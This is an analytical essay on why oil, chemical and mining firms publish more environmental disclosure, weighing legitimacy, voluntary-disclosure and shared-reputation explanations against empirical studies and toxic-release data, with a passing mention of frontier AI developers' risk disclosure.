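# Why disclosure is heaviest in oil, chemical and mining firms, and whether frontier AI fits the pattern

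## What needs explaining, and five possible explanations

Environmental disclosure is the information a company publishes about its effects on the environment. Companies put it in annual reports, sustainability reports, filings with regulators and answers to investor questionnaires. The law requires some of this disclosure, and the rest is voluntary. Many studies find that the amount depends heavily on the industry, with companies that drill, mine, smelt or refine publishing more than companies that lend money or write software.

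An oil company's environmental report will typically cover spills, gas flaring, greenhouse gases, water and the cost of sealing old wells, and it may add a chapter on plans for cleaner energy. A software company can write about the electricity its offices and data centres use, some business travel and some discarded equipment. This difference needs little explanation, since the oil company does more damage and has more to report. It is harder to explain why, as some studies find, firms in dirtier industries publish more whether or not their own records are bad by their industry's standards. If that finding is right, something about belonging to the industry matters. It might be a reporting rule, or a fear that the public will judge every oil company by the worst of them.

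### Terms, and how researchers sort industries

A *high-impact industry* is one whose normal operations do large environmental harm. The usual members are oil, chemicals, mining, metals, paper and electric power. Some researchers write "environmentally sensitive" or "high-profile" instead, though using "high-profile" partly presupposes that visibility is the cause. For frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, *disclosure* means information about the risks and safety of their systems. *Own performance* is a firm's actual record, such as its toxic releases relative to its sales. A "good performer" here is good relative to its industry, since even the cleanest chemical company can release more than any insurer.

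Most researchers sort firms by industry code. They take the code under which a statistical agency or stock exchange files each firm, mark a handful of codes as high-impact and treat the rest as low-impact. The mark then enters a regression, a statistical method that estimates the contribution of each trait while holding the others constant:

$$\text{Disclosure} = a + b \cdot \text{HighImpact} + c \cdot \text{Size} + \text{other traits} + \text{error}$$

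HighImpact is 1 or 0, Size is usually assets or sales, and $b$ is the *industry effect*, the difference between the two groups after the controls. Some researchers leave out the low-impact firms. *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Clarkson, Li and colleagues, 2008) uses a sample of 191 firms from the five most polluting industries in the United States. Researchers can't estimate $b$ from such a sample, but they can compare clean and dirty firms that face roughly similar pressures.

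The 1-or-0 mark can't separate the effects of the different things high-impact firms have in common. They face heavier regulation, run dirtier processes, and often have angrier neighbours and busier trade associations. A positive $b$ is evidence that something these firms share matters, but it doesn't show which thing.

We also need to distinguish how much a firm publishes, how favourable its claims are, and whether those claims match its conduct. A firm can publish two hundred accurate pages that make it look bad, or one flattering page that is false. A study that counts sentences or pages measures only how much the firm publishes.

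### Explanations that concern the single firm

The simplest explanation, which would make the industry effect unsurprising, is that high-impact firms have more to report. Laws on emissions and waste apply mostly to firms that produce them. Company law also requires firms to publish what is material, roughly what a reasonable investor would want to know before buying the shares, so a refinery has to report its cleanup bill but a bank does not have to report its office recycling.

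*Size and visibility* may also explain the pattern. Large firms have staff to write reports, and more shareholders, journalists and campaigners who ask for them. Oil and mining need a lot of capital, so their firms tend to be large. Brammer and Pavelin (2008), in *Factors influencing the quality of corporate environmental disclosure*, found high-quality disclosure both in larger firms and in the sectors closest to environmental concerns, so size alone did not seem to explain it. They found no role for media exposure. This is evidence against the idea that firms disclose because newspapers write about them, but press coverage is only one kind of visibility, and the study measured the quality of disclosure rather than the amount.

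*Legitimacy theory* is the view that firms disclose to keep or regain public acceptance. O'Donovan (2000) writes in *Legitimacy Theory as an Explanation for Corporate Environmental Disclosures* that a corporation must act in line with society's values and norms to survive, and that it will try to look legitimate to groups it thinks can affect its standing. Voluntary disclosure in the annual report is one way to do this. He interviewed senior managers at three large Australian companies about how they decided what to publish, and asked whether they were trying to gain legitimacy, maintain it or repair it after an incident. He concluded that the theory is a major part of the explanation for environmental disclosure. Interviews at three companies are decent evidence that the motive exists, but only weak evidence of how common it is.

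Legitimacy theory predicts that high-impact firms will disclose more than low-impact ones, because their acceptance is less secure. It also predicts that within an industry the worse performers will disclose more than the better ones, because they have more to repair. The theory is compatible with both honest and dishonest disclosure. O'Donovan distinguished substantive tactics from symbolic ones, which include altering how the public perceives the corporation.

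*Voluntary disclosure theory*, which comes from economics, predicts that firms with better environmental records disclose more. Suppose that investors would value three firms at 10, 6 and 2 if they knew the firms' records. Without that information, they value each firm at the average, 6. The cleanest firm gains 4 by publishing its record. Investors then value the two silent firms at their average, 4, so the middle firm gains 2 by publishing as well, and investors can infer that the remaining firm is the dirtiest. Firms stay silent when the cost of publishing exceeds the gain. The theory also requires that outsiders can check the claims, since otherwise the dirtiest firm would publish a copy of the cleanest firm's report. Clarkson and colleagues contrast this theory with legitimacy theory and its relatives, which they call "socio-political" theories and which predict that disclosure falls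 as performance improves.

Voluntary disclosure theory mainly explains differences between firms within an industry. To explain differences between industries, we must also assume that outsiders care more about environmental records in oil than in software, so that an oil company with a good record gains more by disclosing it. This extra assumption seems reasonable.

### Shared reputation

The last explanation starts from the group. If outsiders cannot tell one chemical company from another, the companies hold their standing in common, and each has a reason to protect it whatever its own record. The economist Jean Tirole gave the idea its first formal model. Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, treated a group's reputation as the sum of its members' reputations and asked how the two affect each other over time. An earlier working paper, Tirole (1993), sets out the mechanism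 in four steps:

1. Each member has traits such as honesty or diligence, and its past conduct is evidence about them.
2. Outsiders see that conduct only in part.
3. They fill the gap with the group's record, so each member's prospects depend on how the others have behaved.
4. New members therefore inherit the reputation of the old ones, and adjust their own conduct to it.

The argument depends on the second step, which requires that outsiders see only part of a member's past. Members would have no incentive to behave well for the sake of the group's name if outsiders saw none of their past, and outsiders who saw all of it would learn nothing more from the group's name.

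Suppose that, out of 100 firms, 40 are always careful, 20 are always careless, and 40 are opportunists who take care only when it pays. An outsider who looks into a careless firm's past misses the carelessness half the time. If the opportunists are all behaving well, 90 firms look clean (80 careful ones and 10 careless ones that escaped notice), so a clean-looking firm has an 89% probability of being careful. If the opportunists are all careless, 70 firms look clean but only 40 of them are careful, so the probability drops to 57%, even though the firm's visible record is the same. With perfect information, the probability would be 100% in both cases. With no information, it would be 80% in the first case and 40% in the second, whatever the firm itself had done.

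Tirole then asked when an opportunist will behave. In his model a buyer offers a well-paid task to suppliers she trusts and a poorer one to those she does not. The opportunist stays honest if

$$\frac{G}{1-\delta} < \delta\,(B-b)\,Z$$

where $G$ is the gain from cheating once, $\delta$ is the weight he puts on the next period, $B$ and $b$ are his benefits from the better and the poorer task, and $Z$ is the discounted chance that buyers find him out. The left side is the value of cheating for ever and the right side is what he expects to lose by it. In a group that buyers already distrust, they offer everyone the poorer task, so he has no better task to lose and honesty earns him nothing. The same people, with the same preferences, can thus settle into a trusted group or a distrusted one.

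Which of the two they end up in can depend on history. Tirole considered a single bad period in which all existing members cheat. Those members keep cheating because their records are already stained. Newcomers have clean records, but buyers cannot tell them from old members who were never caught. If turnover is slow enough, newcomers face suspicion for so long that cheating becomes the better choice for them too, and the group never recovers, even after every original offender has left. A one-period crackdown fails for the same reason. Tirole presented this as an example rather than a general law, and in the published article he derived conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation. *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (Levin, 2009) added random change to the model and also found that reputations persist. A group can keep a strong reputation as conditions worsen, and a poor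 reputation may persist even when conditions improve.

Tirole wrote about countries, ethnic groups and the workforces of firms, and management scholars extended his argument to industries. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, adopted the term "reputation commons" for the standing that firms share, by analogy with a fishery that one careless boat can ruin for the rest. A *spillover* is harm to one firm from an accident or scandal at another firm in its industry. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, gave reasons to expect spillovers within an industry. The firms use similar technology, so one failure looks like a sign of others to come. Outsiders would have to spend a lot to learn which firms are different. People also give extreme events too much weight when they judge a group.

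There are many apparent cases of one company's failure hurting others in its industry. Barnett and King quote an executive of the oil company Amoco who complained after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989 that his firm would "have to live with the sins of our brothers". Yue and Ingram cite a market-research index of the energy industry's reputation that fell by 25% after BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Barnett and King also cite a study in which one company's drug recall reduced the value of a portfolio of 50 rival firms by 1%, and in which General Motors lost more from recalls by Ford or Chrysler than the recalling company did.

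Share prices are a loose measure of reputation, though, because a rival's accident can also lead investors to expect stricter rules for everyone. Barnett and King concede that this financial research has not isolated the mechanism. In one example they give, the government could not tell which firms had filled America's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee for the cleanup. The fee cost careful producers money directly, without any change in what the public thought of them.

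A larger gap is that nobody in Tirole's model publishes anything, so it takes a further argument to explain why a shared reputation would lead to heavy disclosure. Firms might disclose to escape their industry's reputation, but if outsiders believed a firm's published record, they would stop judging it by its industry, and voluntary disclosure theory would describe its behaviour. Yue and Ingram likewise argue that a firm that can set itself apart has no commons problem, but they doubt that many firms can. Nike, Gap and Starbucks offered better working conditions than their competitors and still suffered in the backlash against their industries, partly because activists expect responsible firms to give in sooner.

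If a firm can't set itself apart from its industry, it can try to improve the industry's reputation, but its rivals would benefit without contributing, so each firm would be tempted to leave the work to others. The shared-reputation explanation therefore predicts joint action, such as common codes or reporting rules run by a trade association, more clearly than it predicts long reports from individual firms. It also suggests that the worst firms will come under pressure. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a case study of European chlorine companies, treats industry reputation as increasingly a "weak link" good, one whose quality depends on the poorest contributor.

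### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Does the industry effect survive a control for size? | Do good or bad performers disclose more? | Does a rival's accident hurt the firm? | Do firms organise disclosure together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More to report | Yes | Bad, since they have more releases and liabilities to report | Only if it brings new rules or reveals a common hazard | Little reason to, beyond agreeing how to meet a rule |
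| Size and visibility | Mostly not | Neither, at equal size | No prediction | No |
| Legitimacy theory | Yes | Bad | Only if the public turns on the whole industry | Not necessarily; each firm can answer for itself |
| Voluntary disclosure theory | Yes, if outsiders care more about records in that industry | Good | Little, if the firm has shown that it is different | No, unless the scheme keeps bad performers out |
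| Shared reputation | Yes | Neither in particular | Yes, even a good performer | Yes, with pressure on the worst members |

The entry for size needs a qualification, because controlling for assets or sales removes the effect of being large but not necessarily the effect of being visible. A refinery is more conspicuous than an insurer of the same size, so $b$ can include some effect of visibility as well as any effect of industry. With this qualification, a positive $b$ is compatible with all five explanations, and a larger sample or a more exact estimate would not change that.

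The other three columns distinguish the explanations better. Comparing clean and dirty firms within one industry can separate legitimacy theory from voluntary disclosure theory, but not from the possibility that dirty firms simply have more to report, because both predict more disclosure from bad performers. Separating those two requires looking at what the firms write. A legal duty should produce figures on releases and liabilities, while a firm defending its acceptance has reason to add favourable claims. The most distinctive sign of a shared reputation is that a rival's accident harms other firms, especially those with good records. Joint disclosure is harder to interpret, since firms may also band together to fend off regulation, as critics of industry codes suspect, or because their investors have asked all of them for the same information.

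## Annual reports: how much more high-impact industries disclose

The oldest way to measure disclosure is to count the pages, sentences or separate mentions that a company's annual report gives to pollution, energy, staff and charity. Researchers then check which kinds of firm have the highest counts. Cowen, Ferreri and Parker (1987), in *The impact of corporate characteristics on social responsibility disclosure*, did this separately for each type of disclosure in a large set of American annual reports. They found that a firm's size and industry were associated with some types of disclosure but not others.

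Patten (1991), in *Exposure, legitimacy, and social disclosure*, linked the counting of disclosures to legitimacy theory. He used size and industry as measures of a firm's exposure to public pressure, and compared them with profitability. If public pressure leads firms to disclose, large firms and those in polluting industries should disclose more regardless of profit, whereas if managers disclose when they have money to spare, profitable firms should disclose more. Patten found that disclosure was related to size and industry but not to profitability.

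Hackston and Milne (1996), in *Some determinants of social and environmental disclosures in New Zealand companies*, repeated the test on the 1992 reports of New Zealand's top fifty listed firms. They improved the measure by recording the amount of disclosure on a continuous scale, in both pages and sentences. The two counts were highly correlated, which is reassuring because photographs and large type can inflate a page count but not a sentence count. As in Patten's study, size and industry were significantly related to disclosure, but current and earlier profits were not.

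Hackston and Milne also found tentative evidence that companies with a second listing overseas disclosed more. An overseas exchange has its own rules and investors, so these companies may have had reasons to disclose other than public pressure at home.

These counts add social and environmental disclosure together, so a sentence about staff training counts as much as one about a chemical spill. Mining, oil and chemical companies tend to write about the environment, health and safety, while banks and service firms write more about social issues and philanthropy. A combined count therefore probably understates how much more the high-impact firms write about the environment.

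The other weakness is that a "significant" gap can still be small, because the word means only that chance is an unlikely explanation for it. Significant results from small samples also tend to exaggerate the gap, because with fifty firms it has to look fairly big to pass a significance test.

### How a difference in size can look like a difference in industry

High-impact firms are often large, and large firms disclose more, so a simple comparison of averages can mislead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of 100 high-impact firms are large, compared with 30 of 100 low-impact firms. A large low-impact firm publishes 30 sentences on the environment, and a small one publishes 10. Being in a high-impact industry adds 4 sentences at either size.

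| Invented numbers | Large firms | Small firms | Average for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 80 firms, 34 sentences each | 20 firms, 14 sentences each | 30 sentences |
| Low-impact | 30 firms, 30 sentences each | 70 firms, 10 sentences each | 16 sentences |
| Gap | 4 sentences | 4 sentences | 14 sentences |

High-impact firms publish almost twice as much as other firms on average, a difference of 14 sentences. Firm size accounts for 10 of these, because large firms publish 20 more sentences than small ones and their share is 50 percentage points higher in the high-impact group ($0.5 \times 20 = 10$). A regression that controls for size would put the industry effect at the remaining 4.

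The mix of firm sizes can also hide an industry effect. Suppose instead that 80 of the low-impact firms are large and only 30 of the high-impact ones are. Low-impact firms then average 26 sentences and high-impact firms average 20, so the high-impact group appears to disclose less, even though each high-impact firm still publishes 4 more sentences than a low-impact firm of the same size.

If the researcher samples only large firms, the raw gap is already 4, and controlling for size doesn't change it. Many of the real studies use a country's largest listed companies. The two groups in such a sample may hardly differ in size, which makes the industry effect easier to isolate, but we learn nothing about smaller firms.

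### The same test in Spain, Ghana and New Zealand

Reverte, in *Determinants of Corporate Social Responsibility Disclosure Ratings by Spanish Listed Firms*, studied non-financial companies in the IBEX 35, the index of Spain's 35 largest listed firms, in 2005 and 2006. His high-impact group covered mines, oil and gas producers, chemical makers, metal producers, paper and forestry firms, and power, gas and water utilities.

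He used ratings instead of counts, taken from a Spanish network of NGOs, trade unions and consumer groups. The network scored each firm's disclosures from 0 to 4 by how closely they followed international guidelines, most importantly those of the Global Reporting Initiative, a widely used framework for sustainability reports. The scores reflect how completely a firm covers the recommended topics, which a page count can miss.

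High-impact industries accounted for 65% of the firms with above-median ratings and 26% of those below the median. Before controlling for other factors, firms in these industries were rated 0.39 points higher than other firms. The gap fell to 0.25 when Reverte controlled for size, press coverage, ownership, foreign listings, profitability and debt. If industry made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 5.3% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. On a separate rating of the reports' content, the gap fell from 0.46 to 0.36 but remained significant.

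A gap of 0.25 is about half a standard deviation of the ratings. In Reverte's model, a firm's rating would rise by roughly the same amount if its market value were four times larger.

Size can't explain why the gap shrank, because industry and size were almost unrelated in this sample (their correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Press coverage is a better candidate, because it had a correlation of 0.37 with industry and was the strongest single predictor of the ratings, although Brammer and Pavelin had found no role for it.

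Whether Reverte should control for press coverage depends on the question. If newspapers write about an oil company partly because it is an oil company, then holding coverage constant removes part of industry's effect, and 0.25 underestimates the whole effect. The 0.39 may be too high, because it controls for nothing. The true figure could well lie between them, but we can't tell from only 46 observations, in which the same firm can appear once for each year.

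Reverte concluded that legitimacy theory explains the pattern best, because size, press coverage and industry all reflect public visibility. That conclusion seems premature, because firms with more emissions and waste may have had more to report under Spain's first compulsory environmental disclosure rules, introduced in 1998 and 2002, before his sample begins.

Evidence from Ghana points the same way but is much weaker. In *Determinants of environmental disclosures of listed firms in Ghana*, Welbeck, Owusu and colleagues (2017) searched 170 annual reports, covering 17 companies over ten years, for 13 terms taken from the Global Reporting Initiative. They reported that firms in environmentally sensitive industries disclose more (p = 0.032).

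Ten reports from one company provide less evidence than ten from different companies, though, because a firm tends to repeat itself and never changes industry. Adding more years of reports still leaves only 12 sensitive firms to compare with 5 others. When Welbeck and colleagues accounted for the similarity between reports from the same firm, the p-value rose to 0.117 and the industry effect was no longer significant.

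A bigger problem is that the terms counted included "product", "services" and "compliance", which any bank will use to describe its ordinary business. The five firms in the non-sensitive group were four banks and an insurer, and their 50 reports contained those three words 2,465 times, or about 49 times per report. The average for the whole sample, counting all 13 terms, was 39, so the 120 reports from sensitive firms can have averaged no more than about 35. The raw counts are therefore higher for the non-sensitive firms, the opposite of the published conclusion, but neither result is much evidence about environmental disclosure. In the sensitive firms' reports, the word "emissions" appeared 8 times and "biodiversity" 5 times.

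The regression probably produced a positive industry effect for the same reason as the hidden-effect case in the invented example. Welbeck and colleagues measured size by total assets, which include a bank's loans, so banks look very large. Once the regression holds assets constant, it compares a factory with a bank that is small for a bank, and the factory discloses more. The sensitive group was also loosely defined. It included a brewer and a cocoa processor, but only one oil company.

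*Determinants of Social and Environmental Accounting Information Disclosure* (Chand, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) is the closest thing to a repeat of the original test. It aimed to extend Hackston and Milne's work to New Zealand's top fifty firms from 2011 to 2017. About 84% of the firms' reports contained descriptive information on social and environmental matters, and 74% contained figures.

High-profile firms were somewhat more likely to publish figures. The estimated effect would raise a firm's chance from 70% to about 80%, but it was statistically significant in only some versions of the model. Industry had no effect on whether firms published descriptive information. Larger firms were more likely to publish both kinds. As in Spain, industry and size were nearly unrelated (a correlation of 0.06), so size did not distort the industry result.

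Chand and colleagues recorded only whether a firm published anything, so one paragraph scored the same as fifty pages. Because 84% of reports scored "yes" on descriptive information, high-profile firms had little room to score higher than others. The gap in how much firms write could have stayed the same, or even grown, without appearing in this measure, so the results don't show that the industry effect has faded since 1992.

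The difference between figures and descriptions is still mild evidence that high-impact firms disclose more because they have more to report. A firm worried about its public acceptance could easily add more descriptive statements, whereas we'd expect figures from a firm that has emissions to measure or rules to obey.

The sector results are harder to reconcile with the simple idea that dirtier industries disclose more. Service firms were the most likely to disclose on both measures, and retailers were slightly more likely to disclose than energy firms. The exact estimates aren't very reliable, because they compare each sector with technology companies, which made up only 8% of the sample, or about four firms. But the difference between service and energy firms still doesn't fit that idea. One possible reason, which Welbeck and colleagues credit to Cowen, Ferreri and Parker, is that industries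 selling to consumers use disclosure as public relations. If so, some firms in the low-impact group have strong reasons of their own to disclose, and the industry effect depends on how many of them are in the sample.

### What happens when researchers pool the studies

The main evidence against a large industry effect comes from a meta-analysis, which combines many studies into one estimate and so supports a general claim better than single studies of fifty firms or fewer. *Unlocking the link between company attributes and sustainability accounting in shanghai* (2023) pools 43 studies of listed Chinese companies. It reports a correlation of 0.389 between disclosure and firm size, but only 0.061 between disclosure and industry type, which was not statistically significant. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a factor statistically accounts for, which is about 15% for size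 and less than half of 1% for industry.

The table below puts these figures beside the other studies. The Spanish correlations follow from Reverte's results for each trait taken alone.

| Source | Evidence | Correlation of disclosure with size | Correlation of disclosure with high-impact industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverte | 46 yearly observations, Spain | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Chand and colleagues | About 350 yearly observations, New Zealand | 0.25 for both kinds of disclosure | 0.11 for figures, −0.01 for descriptions |
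| *Unlocking the link between company attributes and sustainability accounting in shanghai* | 27 studies for size and 19 for industry, China | 0.389 | 0.061 |

Size has a clear positive correlation with disclosure in every row, while the figure for industry ranges from substantial to nothing. Size is at least the more dependable predictor.

I'd be careful about reading 0.061 as the size of the industry effect, however.

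The 19 studies covered 29,108 yearly observations. If they had all been estimating the same correlation, a value of 0.061 in a sample that large would be about ten standard errors from zero and easily significant, even after a generous allowance for firms that appear year after year. The result was insignificant, so the studies' results must have varied widely, which is different from finding that industry makes no difference. A rough calculation suggests that the true correlations would need a standard deviation of at least 0.13, with a clear positive relationship in some samples and a negative one in others.

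Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies defined industry. According to the 2023 article, heavy disclosure is likely in both polluting and consumer-facing industries. If some of the original studies classified polluters as high-impact and others classified consumer brands that way, an average across them has no clear meaning. The figures are also raw correlations with no control for firm size, so a sample in which the low-impact firms were larger would hide an industry effect, as the invented example shows.

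The article also shows signs of carelessness. It describes Reverte's firms as Portuguese and says that the more profitable ones disclosed more, but he studied Spanish firms and found no effect of profitability. Such mistakes should lower our confidence in the pooled figures, though they don't prove the figures wrong.

The evidence is more favourable in *Determinants of corporate social responsibility disclosure in emerging markets* (Pham, 2025), which pooled 22 studies and reported that firms in environmentally sensitive industries disclose significantly more. Its estimate for firm size was 0.290, somewhat below the Chinese figure. The size estimates again varied, and about 97% of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance.

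This meta-analysis also has problems. Its largest effect by far, 2.872 for firms that export, is about ten times the effect of firm size and comes from a single study. Pham also counts banking, like oil and mining, as having high environmental and social impact, although most researchers consider its impact low. Neither meta-analysis is reliable enough to justify rejecting the other.

They also conflict less than they seem to, because both find a positive association for industry and they cover mostly different countries. Only two of Pham's 22 studies come from East Asia, while seven come from the Middle East. Both results would fit an industry effect that is real on average but varies a lot from sample to sample.

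The reasons disclosure varies are less clear. Ali and Wilson (2023) reviewed 159 studies in *Multi-level analysis on determinants of sustainability disclosure* and argued that firms face different pressures in different places. In developing markets, they wrote, companies feel little pressure from the general public and respond more to international NGOs, the media and foreign buyers. If so, a mining company that sells abroad might disclose heavily in a country where a cement maker serving local builders does not.

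Fifka (2013), in *Corporate Responsibility Reporting and its Determinants in Comparative Perspective*, gives some reason to doubt that geography is the main cause. He grouped 186 studies by region and found that researchers in different regions used different approaches, but found only weak signs that the influence of particular determinants varied between regions.

Differences in measurement seem at least as likely an explanation. Reverte's gap was clearest when reports were rated on their content. Chand and colleagues found a gap in figures but not in descriptions, and the Chinese meta-analysis found a higher correlation for environmental disclosure (0.082) than for social disclosure (0.043). The Ghanaian word count barely captured environmental content, and its result was the hardest to interpret. These are only a handful of studies, and the Chinese difference is tiny, but the pattern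 is what we would see if high-impact firms published more about the environment specifically and broad measures of "social responsibility" diluted the difference.

### What finance chiefs say about their reasons

Counting disclosures can't show why firms make them, so some researchers have asked the firms. In *Corporate environmental reporting*, Wilmshurst and Frost (2000) surveyed the chief financial officers of Australian companies. They asked how much various factors mattered in the decision to disclose environmental information, then compared the answers with what the companies reported.

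Some of the reasons managers gave were loosely associated with more disclosure, and Wilmshurst and Frost claimed only limited support for legitimacy theory. O'Donovan drew a stronger conclusion from his interviews with Australian managers. The two results are compatible because interviews show which reasons managers give, while Wilmshurst and Frost also checked whether those reasons predicted what their companies disclosed.

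A loose match could mean that legitimacy matters less than the theory predicts, and that how much a firm publishes depends more on legal duties, habit or the amount of waste it has to account for. It could also mean that the questionnaire didn't capture the real motive. A finance chief who hopes a longer report will calm angry neighbours has little reason to say so on a form, and may prefer to say that shareholders have a right to the information. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing what firms publish with what they release into the air and water, since pollution records don't depend on what executives say about their motives.

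## American polluters: whether a firm's own record changes what it discloses

American researchers who compare firms' disclosure with their conduct usually measure conduct with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of toxic chemical releases. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The register lets researchers test whether firms in dirty industries disclose heavily regardless of their own records. If they do, two refineries of the same size should disclose about the same amount even when one pollutes five times as much as the other.

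### How researchers turn releases into a firm's record

Cho and Roberts set out the reporting rules in *Environmental Reporting on the Internet by America's Toxic 100* (2008). A facility must report if it has at least ten full-time employees, belongs to a listed sector such as manufacturing, metal mining or coal-fired power, and handles enough of a listed chemical. The threshold is 25,000 pounds a year for a chemical it makes or processes and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in some other way. The list covers more than 600 chemicals.

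These reports describe single facilities, so researchers first add up the releases from each parent company's facilities. They then have to adjust for the company's size. Suppose one firm releases 6 million pounds on sales of $3 billion, and another releases 2 million pounds on sales of $400 million. The first releases three times as much in total, but the second releases 5 pounds per $1,000 of sales, compared with 2 for the first, so most researchers would call the second firm the worse performer.

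Firms in the same industry differ widely on this measure. *The Financial and Capital Market Implications of a Firm's Environmental Performance* (Clarkson 2013) gives figures for 29 American pulp and paper companies. The median firm released about 1.4 pounds per $1,000 of sales. The dirtiest released 14.2 pounds, roughly 750 times as much as the cleanest, which released 0.019. So even within a narrow industry, firms' own records differ enough that disclosure could vary with them.

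Across the whole economy, a firm's environmental impact still depends more on its industry than on anything else about it. *Corporate Environmental Impact*, which puts money values on firms' emissions and water use, attributes about 60% of the variation in impact per dollar of sales to industry. The other 40% includes differences between countries and finer industry groups, as well as between individual firms.

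Pounds per dollar is a crude measure. It counts a pound of a mild irritant the same as a pound of a carcinogen, and a firm's ratio improves when its prices rise, even if its emissions don't change. The Political Economy Research Institute at the University of Massachusetts Amherst weights each air release by how toxic the chemical is and how many people it reaches, and publishes the 100 firms with the highest scores as the Toxic 100. The weighting creates a different problem, because one plant can determine a company's rank. UMass Amherst reported that in a later edition, three of the top five companies were there almost entirely because of chromium or ethylene oxide from a single facility each.

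### Releases matter less in high-impact industries

In *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, Patten (2002) compared firms' releases with their disclosure, controlling for size and industry. Firms with higher releases disclosed more, the opposite of what voluntary disclosure theory predicts.

He also found that releases made more difference to disclosure in low-impact industries than in high-impact ones. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one trait depends on the value of another. To allow for it, a researcher multiplies the two traits together and adds the product to the regression:

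$$\text{Disclosure} = a + b \cdot \text{HighImpact} + c \cdot \text{Size} + d \cdot \text{Releases} + e \cdot (\text{HighImpact} \times \text{Releases})$$

An extra unit of releases adds $d$ to a low-impact firm's disclosure and $d + e$ to a high-impact firm's. Patten's result corresponds to a positive $d$ and a negative $e$.

In an invented example with two firms of equal size, the low-impact firm publishes 4 sentences plus 3 for each pound of pollution it releases per $1,000 of sales. The high-impact firm publishes 16 sentences plus 1 for each pound per $1,000 of sales.

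| Invented numbers | Clean firm (1 pound) | Dirty firm (5 pounds) | Difference made by the firm's own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-impact industry | 7 sentences | 19 sentences | 12 sentences |
| High-impact industry | 17 sentences | 21 sentences | 4 sentences |
| Gap between industries | 10 sentences | 2 sentences | |

In this example, a clean high-impact firm writes almost as much as a dirty one, while a low-impact firm writes little unless its own record is bad. The industry effect therefore depends on the firm's record, with a gap between high-impact and low-impact firms of 10 sentences when both are clean and 2 when both are dirty.

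Legitimacy theory can explain this pattern fairly naturally. The public already watches chemical companies, so even a clean one has to account for itself, whereas a furniture maker attracts attention only once somebody notices its solvents. A shared industry reputation or an industry-wide reporting rule would produce the same pattern. The interaction therefore gives some support to the idea that high-impact firms disclose regardless of their record, but it doesn't show why they would. The support is only partial because the effect of releases is weaker in these firms, which doesn't mean there is none.

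The difference between industries could also come from fitting a straight line to the data. Suppose every firm adds 4 sentences of disclosure each time its releases double. A low-impact firm that goes from 1 pound to 2 adds 4 sentences for one extra pound, while a high-impact firm that goes from 8 pounds to 16 adds 4 sentences for eight extra pounds. A straight-line regression would then find that releases matter much less per pound in the high-impact industry. High-impact firms do release more, so this is a realistic worry. Measuring releases in proportional terms, or ranking firms within their industries, would help to rule it out.

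### Comparing clean and dirty firms of the same size

Another way to separate the effect of industry from that of a firm's own record is to divide similar-sized firms into four groups, according to whether their industry is high- or low-impact and whether their record is better or worse. Comparing the two high-impact groups shows the effect of a firm's own record in those industries. Comparing the two groups with better records shows whether industry matters for firms that have done little wrong.

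Cho and Patten (2007), in *The Role Of Environmental Disclosures As Tools Of Legitimacy*, used this design on companies' financial reports. They measured each firm's own record using ratings from KLD, which rates companies for socially responsible investors. They counted monetary disclosures, such as spending on pollution control, separately from non-monetary ones, such as policy statements, and left out anything about litigation. Leaving out litigation was sensible, because dirty firms get sued more and would otherwise score higher on disclosure for that reason alone.

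The four groups of firms differed in their use of both monetary and non-monetary items, and Cho and Patten concluded that the results further supported the view that companies use disclosure to gain legitimacy. Separating the two kinds of item is useful because a firm risks almost nothing by stating a policy, while a wrong dollar figure in an annual filing exposes it to trouble.

Some of the environmental disclosure in these filings is compulsory, which makes it harder to infer a firm's motive for disclosing. But Cho (2007), in *Organizational Legitimacy and the Strategic Use of Accounting Information*, cites work by the Environmental Protection Agency and the Government Accountability Office that found violations of the disclosure rules. Managers therefore seem to exercise some choice even over compulsory disclosure.

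KLD's environmental ratings also have to be used carefully, because they count publishing a substantive environmental report as a "strength." A study that uses the whole rating therefore partly compares disclosure with itself. Using only the "concerns," which KLD lists separately, avoids this. *Corporate Environmental Impact* also found that environmental ratings in general correlated moderately with measured impact across the economy, but not among firms in the same industry. If that was true of KLD's ratings at the time, a firm rated a better performer than others in its industry may not have been much cleaner.

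Cho and Roberts replaced the ratings with the Toxic 100. They formed four groups of 19 firms with similar revenue in 2005, and in November 2006 they scored each firm's website. The content score gave one point for each of 21 environmental topics the site covered, and the presentation score gave one point for each of 20 design and technology features. The averages were as follows.

| Website score | Toxic 100 firms | Other firms | Difference made by the firm's own record |
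|---|---|---|---|
| Content, high-impact industries | 5.11 | 3.47 | 1.64 |
| Content, low-impact industries | 5.26 | 2.74 | 2.52 |
| Presentation, high-impact industries | 6.68 | 3.42 | 3.26 |
| Presentation, low-impact industries | 5.84 | 2.37 | 3.47 |

In both high-impact and low-impact industries, the worse polluters covered more topics and had more polished websites, and all four differences are statistically significant. The type of industry had no significant effect. Among the Toxic 100 firms, those in low-impact industries scored slightly higher on content than those in high-impact industries.

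The content scores look like a weak version of Patten's interaction. A bad record adds 2.52 points in low-impact industries and 1.64 in high-impact ones. The industry gap is 0.73 points among the cleaner firms and disappears among the Toxic 100 firms. But the difference between the two effects of a bad record is only 0.88 points, and its standard error, estimated from the published test statistics, is about 1 point. With 19 firms in a group, the difference could easily be chance.

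I wouldn't conclude from this study that industry is unimportant. Its firms all came from a list of companies with toxic releases, so the low-impact group contained other industrial firms rather than banks and software companies. Cho and Roberts also left electric power out of their high-impact codes, so any coal-burning utility in the sample would have counted as low-impact. And they dropped companies whose websites had no environmental information. If low-impact firms were more likely to disclose nothing, this exclusion removed part of the industry effect.

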